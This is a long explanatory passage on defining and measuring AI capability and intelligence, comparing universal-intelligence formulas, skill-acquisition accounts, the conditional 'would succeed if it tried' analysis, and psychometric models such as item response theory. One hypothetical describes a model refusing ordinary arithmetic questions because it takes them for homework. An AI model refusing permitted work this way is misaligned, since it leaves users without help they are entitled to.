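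*GYROval* (2026) cites some direct evidence that invariance fails, from a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 language models and 29 psychometric questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, and their answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. The models' answers had correlations of +0.61 to +0.81, which suggests that a model inclined to agree with one statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias of this sort accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

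A mathematics question has a right answer, so a tendency to agree with everything would not produce a high score. The main demonstration in *Position* also uses a personality test. These findings give a reason to check ability tests for invariance, but they don't show that ability tests lack it.

A defender of the human-based frameworks can reply that comparing performance does not require invariance. If a system outperforms 80% of adults on a set of puzzles under the same conditions, that is true whatever the puzzles measure. The defender can add that full invariance is too strict a standard, since *GYROval* cites evidence that a well-known index of human values does not meet it across countries. Testers can also reduce the risk by using several kinds of task for each faculty, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their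 method and say researchers still have to find out how the faculties relate to performance in real work.

This is a good defence of the comparison with people, but it doesn't justify the names given to the faculties. The claim "It beat 80% of adults on these puzzles" can be neutral between theories of intelligence, whereas "It reasons better than 80% of adults" depends on the puzzles measuring reasoning in the machine, which the human data cannot establish.

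### Reward across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that did not start from human beings. In words, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of what the agent observes next and of the reward it receives. The environment could be a game of chess, for example, with a reward for winning. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The formula multiplies the expected reward in each environment by a weight,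 2^(−K(μ)), and adds the results to give the agent's universal intelligence, Υ.

The weight depends on K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The environments cannot all have the same weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

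On this account, capability is expected reward, regardless of what goes on inside the agent. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it would do well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

The amount of practice an agent needed before the test also doesn't affect its score under the formula, but the time it spends learning during the test does. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to get 0.9 in every round with one that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores and then gets 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but by round 1,000 the second is ahead. Because the total reward in an environment cannot exceed 1, each environment determines how much early success adds to the score.

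Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the measure is a theoretical definition and is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

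A deeper problem is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine. They point out that changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. But each bit halves or doubles a weight, so a 10-bit change alters the weight by a factor of 1,024.

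This could change how systems A and B rank. If the three tasks were the only environments, and their shortest descriptions on one machine took 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and A would score higher, by about 0.71 to 0.53. On another machine, the shortest descriptions might take 2 bits for the first task, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. A's total would then fall to 0.49 while B's stayed at 0.53, so B would rank higher even though neither system had changed.

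Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect of the choice of machine can be as large as one likes. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, is by definition the most intelligent agent on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter described an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. If a different choice of machine gives that environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. They also showed that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score as close to the top as one likes.

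Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but excluding them would require a definition of a natural machine, and they report that no one has found a satisfactory one. Requiring the machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions another suggestion from Legg and Hutter, to pick the machine with the fewest internal states. People could agree on that convention, but someone whose favourite system did badly could reasonably ask why that kind of simplicity should decide what counts as intelligent.

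### Efficiency in acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations, but the adult can do far more. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence lies in learning and that skill is only its product. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its initial knowledge (its priors), its amount of experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond that experience. His work led to the ARC-AGI tests.

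Chollet worries that developers can use enough training data or built-in knowledge to make a system do well on any task known in advance, even if it cannot cope with a new one. We therefore cannot infer much about the model's intelligence from its 80 correct mathematics answers until we know what it learned from. A supporter of Chollet could accept that the model is capable at mathematics, in the ordinary sense that it gets the answers right, and still deny that this shows much intelligence.

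B gained far more skill per example than A, but that is not enough to prove that B is better on this account. B's developer may have built in a lot of knowledge about the tasks. If that knowledge was worth 2,000 examples, B needed the equivalent of 2,010 to reach 0.6, and A was the more efficient learner. Skill gained per example also depends on when practice stops. A may also have reached 0.6 on every task after 10 examples, then used the other 990 to improve on two of them. To compare the systems fairly, a tester would need their scores at several stages of practice and some estimate of their prior knowledge.

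Chollet's solution is to build tests on knowledge that every person is born with. Drawing on developmental psychology, he lists four kinds, which cover solid objects that persist, things that act on goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry. His tests would avoid language and anything else that people have to learn. Relying on this list commits a tester to a theory of child development, and Chollet accepts that psychologists are not certain which knowledge is innate.

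Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale. He thinks human intelligence is general only within a limited range, like physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so we could extract a general factor of fitness, but even a very fit person could not survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Any measure needs some range of tasks, and Chollet argues that AI researchers should use the human range because it is the only one they can assess meaningfully.

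*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all that people ordinarily mean by the word. For example, an experienced surgeon who now learns slowly still seems intelligent in the operating theatre.

### Adaptation and prediction

Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and may face tasks nobody planned for. On this view, a calculator is not intelligent, however accurate it is, because its designers gave it everything it needs for a fixed set of problems. AIXI does not qualify either, because it has unlimited computing power.

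The figures given are not enough to rank A and B on Wang's account. B's small amount of practice counts in its favour, but a supporter of Wang would also ask how much time and computing power each system used, and whether it could have handled a fourth task that arrived without warning. The same questions apply to the mathematics test. For Wang, the model's 80 correct answers would be weaker evidence of intelligence if it had unlimited time for each question than if it had to divide its time among several urgent problems.

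Chen compares six definitions of intelligence using Carnap's criteria, an approach borrowed from Wang. The definitions are success in IQ tests, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, efficient learning, and prediction. Chen thinks that even prediction, the best of them, is incomplete, because it does not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. Someone who correctly forecasts rain every morning but never takes an umbrella seems to lack part of intelligence. Chen therefore defines intelligence as a combination of predicting the future accurately and being able to benefit from the predictions.

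Language models learn by predicting the next word, which seems to fit Chen's account, but it is harder to say what it would mean for a model to benefit. A good answer may benefit only the person who asked. The figures for A and B include neither predictions nor benefits, so Chen's account gives no ranking unless the tester adds the assumption that the scores are themselves the benefit. A's higher average would then count in its favour.

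### Doubts about a general capacity

Some accounts of intelligence do not require an overall ranking. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of it. A system is intelligent with respect to a drawing style if suitable judges can hardly tell its drawings from genuine ones. Ng allows that a system may be intelligent even if it has memorised its answers or cannot learn anything new. He cites pigeons that learned to recognise breast cancer in tissue images with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. By his definition, they were highly intelligent at that task even though they could not write code.

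On this view, A is more intelligent than B at the first two tasks and less intelligent at the third. One can still call a system more general if it succeeds with a wider range of concepts, but its successes need not come from any single capacity. Ng treats the learning speed that Chollet cares about as a separate matter worth measuring.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, question whether a language model is the kind of thing the other accounts apply to. They see such models as a way for people to draw on what other people have written and learned, and compare them to writing, print and markets. Legg and Hutter consider the related question of whether a library is intelligent because it contains a lot of knowledge. They answer that knowledge counts only if the system can use it for some purpose, which an ordinary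 library cannot do.

Someone who thinks of models in this way would read the 80 correct answers as a measure of how well the model passes on mathematics that people already knew. The natural follow-up is to test whether people with the model solve more problems than people with a textbook. The comparison with print is less convincing for an agent that pursues a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one. A tester may need to know what such a system can do by itself, whether or not it is best understood as a technology for sharing knowledge.

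Embodied accounts hold that intelligence depends on having a body and acting in the world. Chen cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI systems cannot have genuine intelligence because they lack bodies. Chen responds by considering only AI agents that can sense and move as people do. This may not satisfy someone who thinks a body matters because it can get hungry or hurt, and who would say that a machine with a camera and a robot arm can do neither. Among the human-based frameworks, Burnell and colleagues include control of a body under generation, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind alone.

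Dreyfus's argument is about intelligence, so someone who accepts it could still agree that a model without a body is capable of filling in a tax return. That person and a supporter of Legg and Hutter could use the same test and accept the same result, as long as neither took "capable" to mean "intelligent".

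## Capability as what a system would do if it tried

Separating "capable" from "intelligent" doesn't settle what "capable" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" as an ability claim, like "Jian can hit a home run". Such a claim is about general ability, so it can be true even if Jian misses the next pitch. Philosophers have analysed claims like this about people since the early twentieth century. Harding and Sharadin adapt this work to models without assuming that a model is an agent.

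### Why reliable success is not enough

A single success is not enough to show that a system has an ability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM will occasionally give the right answer to 23 + 34, but nobody would conclude that it can add.

An obvious improvement is to require success on many questions. It also seems unfair to judge a model by one set of conditions, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. These two thoughts lead to the analysis that Harding and Sharadin believe most machine-learning researchers use:

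M can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which M reliably does X.

The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for turning the model's predictions into text.

However, someone can succeed reliably for the wrong reason. In Harding and Sharadin's main example, Kevin correctly sorts real Ming vases from forgeries. He may have seen these vases before and memorised which were which. Or the forgeries may be in worse condition than the real ones, and he is sorting by condition. He could even be guessing and getting extraordinarily lucky, which is also the only way UNIFORM could pass a long test.

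Models also succeed for the wrong reasons. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a published set of cause-and-effect questions. In another, BERT, an older model, did well at judging whether a conclusion followed from premises, mostly by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples researchers wrote to make those rules give the wrong answer.

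The prompt can also supply the answer. Suppose a tester writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The tester could write a similar prompt for every sum, each containing the right total. The model would then reliably give correct totals under those conditions, so the simple analysis would count it as capable of addition even though it was only copying numbers.

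### Competence and performance

A system can also fail at something it is able to do. For example, Kevin might misjudge vases in a badly lit room. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it can do, from its performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. They often describe competence as knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who doubts that machines know things. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this problem by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions.

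Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives examples from psychology of how to tell whether a failure is only one of performance. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

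Better conditions do not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees and people differ in competence.

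Firestone wants comparisons between people and machines to be "species-fair" in the same way. Testers might give a machine human-like limitations, give people machine-like ones, or adapt the task to each. People see sharply only at the centre of their vision, while an image-recognition program may receive a picture equally sharp everywhere. The program may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, even though people can call an object whatever they like.

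*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching the human and machine evaluations as closely as possible, down to the individual trials. But using the same questions does not guarantee a fair comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, although only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

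To make conditions fair, a tester has to decide which of a test's demands are incidental to the ability. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as incidental if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of what the test is meant to measure. Their example is asking a model which of two sentences is better English. Researchers often got better results by checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability to, because the model then didn't have to express a judgement about grammar. Treating that demand as incidental is convincing if the ability is sensitivity to grammar, but not if it is explaining grammar to a student.

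### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin try to handle lucky successes and misleading failures together. Their idea is roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. In full:

A system M can do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which M reliably succeeds at X across the questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

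On this account, a model is "trying" when its output meets the "if" part. This means that we can predict its outputs better by supposing that it is, for example, adding than by supposing that it is copying a number or answering at random. It does not imply that the model wants anything.

This needs a test. Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input and observing what happens to the output. A relevant change alters the problem, such as replacing 23 with 24. An irrelevant one alters only the wording, such as replacing "+" with "plus". If the model is trying to add, its output should change in response to relevant changes and stay the same in response to irrelevant ones. Here is how four models might respond:

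| What the model is doing | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 plus 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Obeying an instruction to output 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Choosing a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | 52 | 55 |
| Multiplying | 782 | 816 | 782 |

The test correctly excludes the model that always outputs 57, because its answer doesn't change when the numbers do. It also excludes the random model, because the new wording changes its answer. But the multiplying model passes, because its answer changes with the numbers and not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin recognise that a tester therefore also has to compare addition with other explanations of the outputs, and they recommend looking for inputs where the rival explanations predict different outputs.

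To evaluate a model, a tester chooses questions and a criterion for success, then runs the questions under several sets of background conditions. The tester discards every output that fails the test for trying and checks how often the model succeeds on the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

Suppose a model gets 54 out of 100 sums right but refuses to answer another 40 because it takes them for homework. Its refusals do not change when the numbers do, so the tester discards them as non-attempts, which leaves 54 right out of 60, or 90%. If it had refused 97 sums and got the other three right, its perfect record would be very weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin accept that the more outputs a tester discards, the less reliable the result. They also want testers to register in advance how they will decide whether a model tried. Otherwise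 a tester could make any model look perfect by dismissing every wrong answer as something other than an attempt.

Even an honest tester can find it hard to tell a failed attempt at one task from success at another. A model might add each column correctly but never carry, so that it answers 52 for 27 + 35 and 53 for 28 + 35, however the question is worded. If it is trying to add, it fails often enough for us to say that it can't add. But "adding the columns without carrying" predicts its answers better than "adding" does. If that is what it is trying to do, it never tries to add, so the tester has to discard all its answers and learns nothing about whether it can add.

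The definition also has trouble with a model that never tries. Harding and Sharadin imagine a developer training a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to produce hate speech. We would probably say that the model had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Carnap's burnt match raised a similar difficulty, since a definition of the form "if … then" can give odd results when the "if" part is never true. Harding and Sharadin borrow one repair from work on human abilities, which is to require that the model could realistically do something that would result in hate speech. They suggest measuring how realistic an action is by the probability that the model will do it.

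### Which changes are relevant

The conditional analysis does not mention intelligence, but it may still depend on contested theories of it. A tester has to decide which changes are relevant, which seems to require a theory of the ability. One might reply that the task description settles this. If the task is to add two numbers, then changing a number is relevant and changing "+" to "plus" is not, regardless of what intelligence is.

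This reply works for addition, because arithmetic determines the right answer to every sum and people who disagree about intelligence still agree about arithmetic. The reply also helps decide whether a shortcut counts. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a program could store all the answers. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a giant table of memorised sums would be competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases. Harding and Sharadin, however, think it would be fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase. The two views are easier to reconcile once the task is clear, because a table of all two-digit sums covers every case of adding two-digit numbers, but not every case of adding numbers of any length.

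Harding and Sharadin also allow claims about capability in a particular setting. An auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised could rely on him to spot forgeries, though Kevin has no general ability to detect them. Ng allows that memorised skill can be intelligence and Chollet does not, but both could accept this description of Kevin.

The reply works less well when the name of the ability does not determine the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ). Models did well on these, but some did much worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another answered that the shuffled puzzles also require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running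 code. Both sides could accept the scores, but they disagreed about whether coping with an unfamiliar alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy, and a description of the puzzles cannot settle that.

Understanding a story is harder still. Suppose a model reads that Anna left her umbrella in a café and went back for it when it started to rain, and a tester asks what the story is about. The tester then adds that the umbrella had belonged to Anna's late father. Someone who thinks understanding a story means keeping track of events could call this detail irrelevant, since Anna still goes back for her umbrella. Someone who thinks it means grasping why events matter to the characters would expect a different answer. If the tester specified that the model should report only the events, the two would agree that the model can do that, but they would still disagree about whether it understands the story.

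Harding and Sharadin mention further limits to their test. In translation, they suggest, any change to the input may be relevant, which leaves no irrelevant changes to try. It can also be unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out memorisation. And because the test measures only behaviour, it cannot distinguish understanding from sensitivity to which words tend to occur together when both would always produce the same outputs. They think researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model. That could reveal how it reaches its answers, but people would still need to agree on which internal processes amount to understanding.

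### Where the system ends

So far "M" has stood for a model, but people rarely use a model by itself. The company that provides it may add hidden instructions, a search tool and a filter that blocks certain outputs. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token, and they treat everything else as background conditions. On this view, the harness that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 brought out a capability the model already had. If the system is instead the model together with its harness, the two scores belong to two systems with different capabilities.

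Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. They add that when the surrounding software becomes especially complex, it may be better to speak of a new model. This is sensible but leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose a harness passes every sum to a calculator. The final answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so the combined system passes the test for trying to add, but it would be misleading to give the model all the credit.

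If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would lack the capability to produce such outputs, but Harding and Sharadin would say that the model still had it. They compare the model to a fragile vase wrapped in so much padding that nobody can break it at the moment. A buyer who can use only the filtered product may care mainly about what the whole system can do. If the developer publishes the model itself, anyone can remove the filter, and the model's own capabilities matter more.

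Some techniques are hard to classify as either drawing out an existing capability or adding a new one. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded how the internal activity of a language model, Qwen1.5-14B, changed when a prompt led it to reason step by step. They adapted that difference to a smaller model, Qwen1.5-7B, and added it to the smaller model's internal activity while it answered questions. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. They call a capability "latent" if prompting or this kind of steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need training to acquire it.

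Harding and Sharadin say they identify a model by its parameters (the numbers set by training) and architecture, or in other words by the function it computes. Steering changes the function but leaves the parameters the same, so the two descriptions no longer identify the same model. The addition also came from a larger model. One could treat the addition as an unusual background condition or the result as a new system. Neither choice requires a theory of intelligence, but people who choose differently will disagree about what Qwen1.5-7B can do.

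Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a new model because it changes the parameters. But if a model succeeds after very little training, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

### Four definitions from 2026

Researchers who build models often define capability for their own purposes. Balasubramanian and colleagues define it by an average score:

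E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m is the model's score on question q with prompt p, E is the average over a range of questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The average has to be significantly above the baseline, and small changes in wording must not affect it much. This differs from the conditional analysis, which uses the best conditions. Suppose a model scores 90% with one prompt and 10% with nine others. Its average is 18%, but Harding and Sharadin could still call it capable, provided the good prompt did not give away the answers.

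Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define capability separately for each problem, by the probability that the model solves it on one attempt. A model is capable of solving a problem if that probability is at least 0.125, an average of one success in eight attempts. It is incapable if the probability is below about 0.023, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. A problem is "transitional" if the probability falls between these thresholds.

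Their definition matters for a dispute about whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, creates new capabilities or only brings out existing ones. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each right with an independent probability of 0.3. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, so it counts as incapable. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, that chance rises to 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, and the model has gained a capability by this definition even if it has learned no new kind of step. Wang and colleagues call a probability of 0.125 a mark of reliable solvability, but a model with that probability has only about a 66% chance of solving the problem at least once in eight independent attempts. Harding and Sharadin let the required reliability depend on the capability, since even rare success may be worrying for hate speech,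 for example.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. It groups items by the information provided, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form the answer must take. Repeated failures on mathematics problems that need the same operations may reveal a weakness, whereas a single failure shows little.

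Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, separate a model's ability at one step of a task from its mistakes at earlier steps. They tested 12 models that process images as well as text, and measured how often each solved a step with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with incorrect ones. Without help, the models did worst on cognitive tasks, with an average success rate of 0.41. With correct earlier answers, that rate rose to 0.72, higher than on spatial and temporal tasks. In one example, supplying the answer to a single earlier step raised success on the final question from 0.27 to 0.65.

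These experiments are close to what Firestone recommends, but they require researchers to judge beforehand which steps a task contains. On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better even with incorrect earlier answers than with no help. Some of the improvement from correct answers may therefore come from having the problem laid out in steps, and not only from removing earlier mistakes.

None of the four definitions mentions intelligence, but applying them to the same model can still produce conflicting results. Li and colleagues gave a model further training, and its score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, fell by 46.82% to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because an error in the training setup had stopped it from learning when to end its output. This made its reasoning look worse than it was. After they corrected the error and trained the model again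 on the same data, it scored 66.44.

The damaged model that scored 25.14 lacks the capability if the baseline for the average score is 40. On Wang and colleagues' definition, whether it has the capability depends on how its successes are distributed across problems. If it had about a 25% chance on every problem, it would count as capable of solving all of them, but if it always solved a quarter of them and never solved the rest, it would be capable of only that quarter. Li and colleagues would attribute the failures to the required form of the answer rather than to reasoning. Hu and colleagues' method might still give it a low score, because correct answers to earlier steps would not teach it to stop writing.

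Harding and Sharadin treat the method of producing text from the model as a background condition. Using software to cut off the output after the first answer might therefore show that the damaged model could do the reasoning all along. The score of 66.44 is only indirect evidence of this, because under their rule it belongs to a different model.

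## Capability as a quantity inferred from scores

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people long before language models existed. An exam result depends on what a student knows, but also on which questions came up and how well the student slept. Psychologists therefore developed statistical models that treat ability as a hidden quantity and estimate it from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson mostly have these models in mind when they argue that every AI evaluation relies on a theory of capability.

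### Four ways to get from answers to ability

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, describes a score as

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the "true score" and ε is random error. The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true score. If a student could take many equivalent versions of a test, their average score would approach θ. Every question counts equally, so a language model that gets 80 out of 100 has an estimated ability of 80%. According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all AI evaluations work this way.

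Random error is a reasonable assumption for a student who occasionally misreads a question. It is less reasonable for a language model that does worse whenever a question has a certain format, because more questions in that format will not cancel the error. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for the wording of the question (x), the settings of the model (h) and the surrounding context (c):

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

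The subscript i refers to an individual question. To recover θᵢ, a tester has to assume that the effect of wording averages to zero across all the natural ways of asking the question. But most benchmarks include only one wording of each question, and the same few people often write all the questions in a similar style.

Item response theory takes into account that some questions are harder than others. Kearns gives a version for multiple-choice tests:

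P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

θ is now the test-taker's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing the answer. α is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With four options, c is 0.25. If α is 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 91% for an ability 2 units higher and falls to 34% for one 2 units lower.

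Under this theory, two language models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Suppose each model answers a different one of two questions correctly, and one question discriminates much better than the other. The model that answered the more discriminating question correctly gets the higher estimate. In the simplest version of the theory, which ignores guessing and gives all questions the same discrimination, two models with the same total on the same test get the same estimate, even if one of them got harder questions right.

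Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a checklist of skills. The tester draws up a table of the skills each question needs, such as addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. Someone with the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and someone without them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. The tester also has to decide whether a question needs all of its listed skills or any one of them, as it might if it can be solved in several ways. If s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, an AI model that can add but not subtract has a 20% chance on a question that needs both skills and a 90% chance on one that needs either.

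Bayesian network skill models also connect the skills to one another. A tester might specify that long division depends on subtraction. After every answer, the network updates the probability that the test-taker has mastered each skill. Suppose the tester starts with a 50% probability that an AI model can subtract, and the AI model gets a subtraction question right. With the same chances of slipping and guessing, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Because the skills are connected, the probability that the AI model can do long division also rises.

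### One set of answers, four estimates

Jo and Wilson tried all four approaches on seven small open-source models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters each. The models attempted eight tasks. Four were simple word puzzles, such as deciding which of two words has more letters. The other four came from BBH and included spotting sarcasm and choosing a film similar to four others. Jo and Wilson asked each question in 20 wordings so they could account for the effect of wording in all four approaches.

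Classical test theory and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, but item response theory used fewer questions and separated some models whose average scores were indistinguishable. The two methods could also rate the same result differently. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

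This ordering may seem backwards to a human reader, who would probably find it easier to say whether a list of words includes an animal than to detect sarcasm. In item response theory, difficulty usually means difficulty for some group of test-takers, so it could change with a different group. Jo and Wilson leave open what it would mean for a problem to be intrinsically difficult for an AI system.

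The two skill-based approaches gave similar estimates for most skills, but not for social reasoning. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could explain the language models' poor film recommendations. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, a skill that affected both film recommendation and a task about judging causes. The language models did badly on both tasks but better on sarcasm. A lack of world knowledge could therefore explain much of the failure, and the network's estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

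This comparison changed both the list of skills and the type of statistical model. Jo and Wilson's explanation depends on the list, and someone could also have added world knowledge to the cognitive diagnostic model. The answers were the same in both analyses, and a tester who left out world knowledge would have had no reason to suspect that the AI models were better at social reasoning than they seemed.

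### Is a theory of capability a theory of intelligence?

Jo and Wilson's experiment supports their claim that capability estimates depend on a theory, but the theory can be much weaker than a theory of intelligence. Classical test theory does not describe what happens inside the test-taker. Item response theory assumes that one or a few numbers can account for the pattern of answers, an assumption testers can check against the data. It does not specify whether those numbers reflect quick learning, a good memory or a lot of training. A supporter of Chollet and someone who cares only about useful skills could both use it. They would disagree about which questions belong in the test, but none of the four approaches settles that.

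The skill-based approaches can come closer to relying on a theory of intelligence. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see that 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. The claim that recommending a film needs social reasoning is more contentious, because it is about how a mind does the task. A language model might instead recall which films people tend to mention together, in which case its success would be weak evidence of social reasoning.

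Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which testers explain what a higher score means and what structure they think the tasks have. Testers would also list the sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and check whether their conclusions survive under other plausible theories. Jo and Wilson do not try to identify the correct theory, but the card would at least let someone who rejected a tester's theory see which conclusions depended on it.

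Some researchers may find this unnecessary because they see benchmarks as engineering tools, a view Jo and Wilson consider. A developer comparing two training methods needs a quick, standard number, and an average is easy to calculate and explain. If it tends to rise when the product gets better, it may not matter exactly what it measures. Jo and Wilson accept this use of benchmarks but point out that even averaging involves treating some differences as meaningful and others as noise. Their reply is most convincing when the score is used outside development, for instance if the company advertises it as proof that the model can reason.

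Another view is that a benchmark should predict real outcomes, such as failures after release or user satisfaction, and doesn't need to measure a skill anyone can name. Jo and Wilson agree that real outcomes may be the final test of a benchmark, but they think an explicit theory makes it clearer what a score is predicting. Burden also thinks evaluation is fundamentally about prediction, and treats this as a reason to measure capabilities. If a job involves harder cases than the test did, the difficulty of the cases a system can handle should predict its performance better than its success rate on the test.

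Kearns tested whether estimates of hidden capabilities help with prediction, using the results of 4,395 language models on 19 BBH tasks. One estimation method assumed that benchmarks have no quirks of their own, such as confusing instructions. Another allowed for such quirks, and its estimates better predicted scores on tasks that Kearns had held back. People can accept this as a reason to prefer the second method without agreeing on what the capabilities are. However, Kearns was predicting scores on other test questions, and predicting how a model will perform at work is a further step.

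### Looking for one general factor

If a single ability explained most test results, testers could measure it without agreeing on a list of skills. Several studies have looked for such an ability by applying factor analysis to the scores of many language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early attempt with only 29 models, identified three related factors, which it labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Kearns notes that the fit was below the usual standard in social science, as the researchers expected with so few models.

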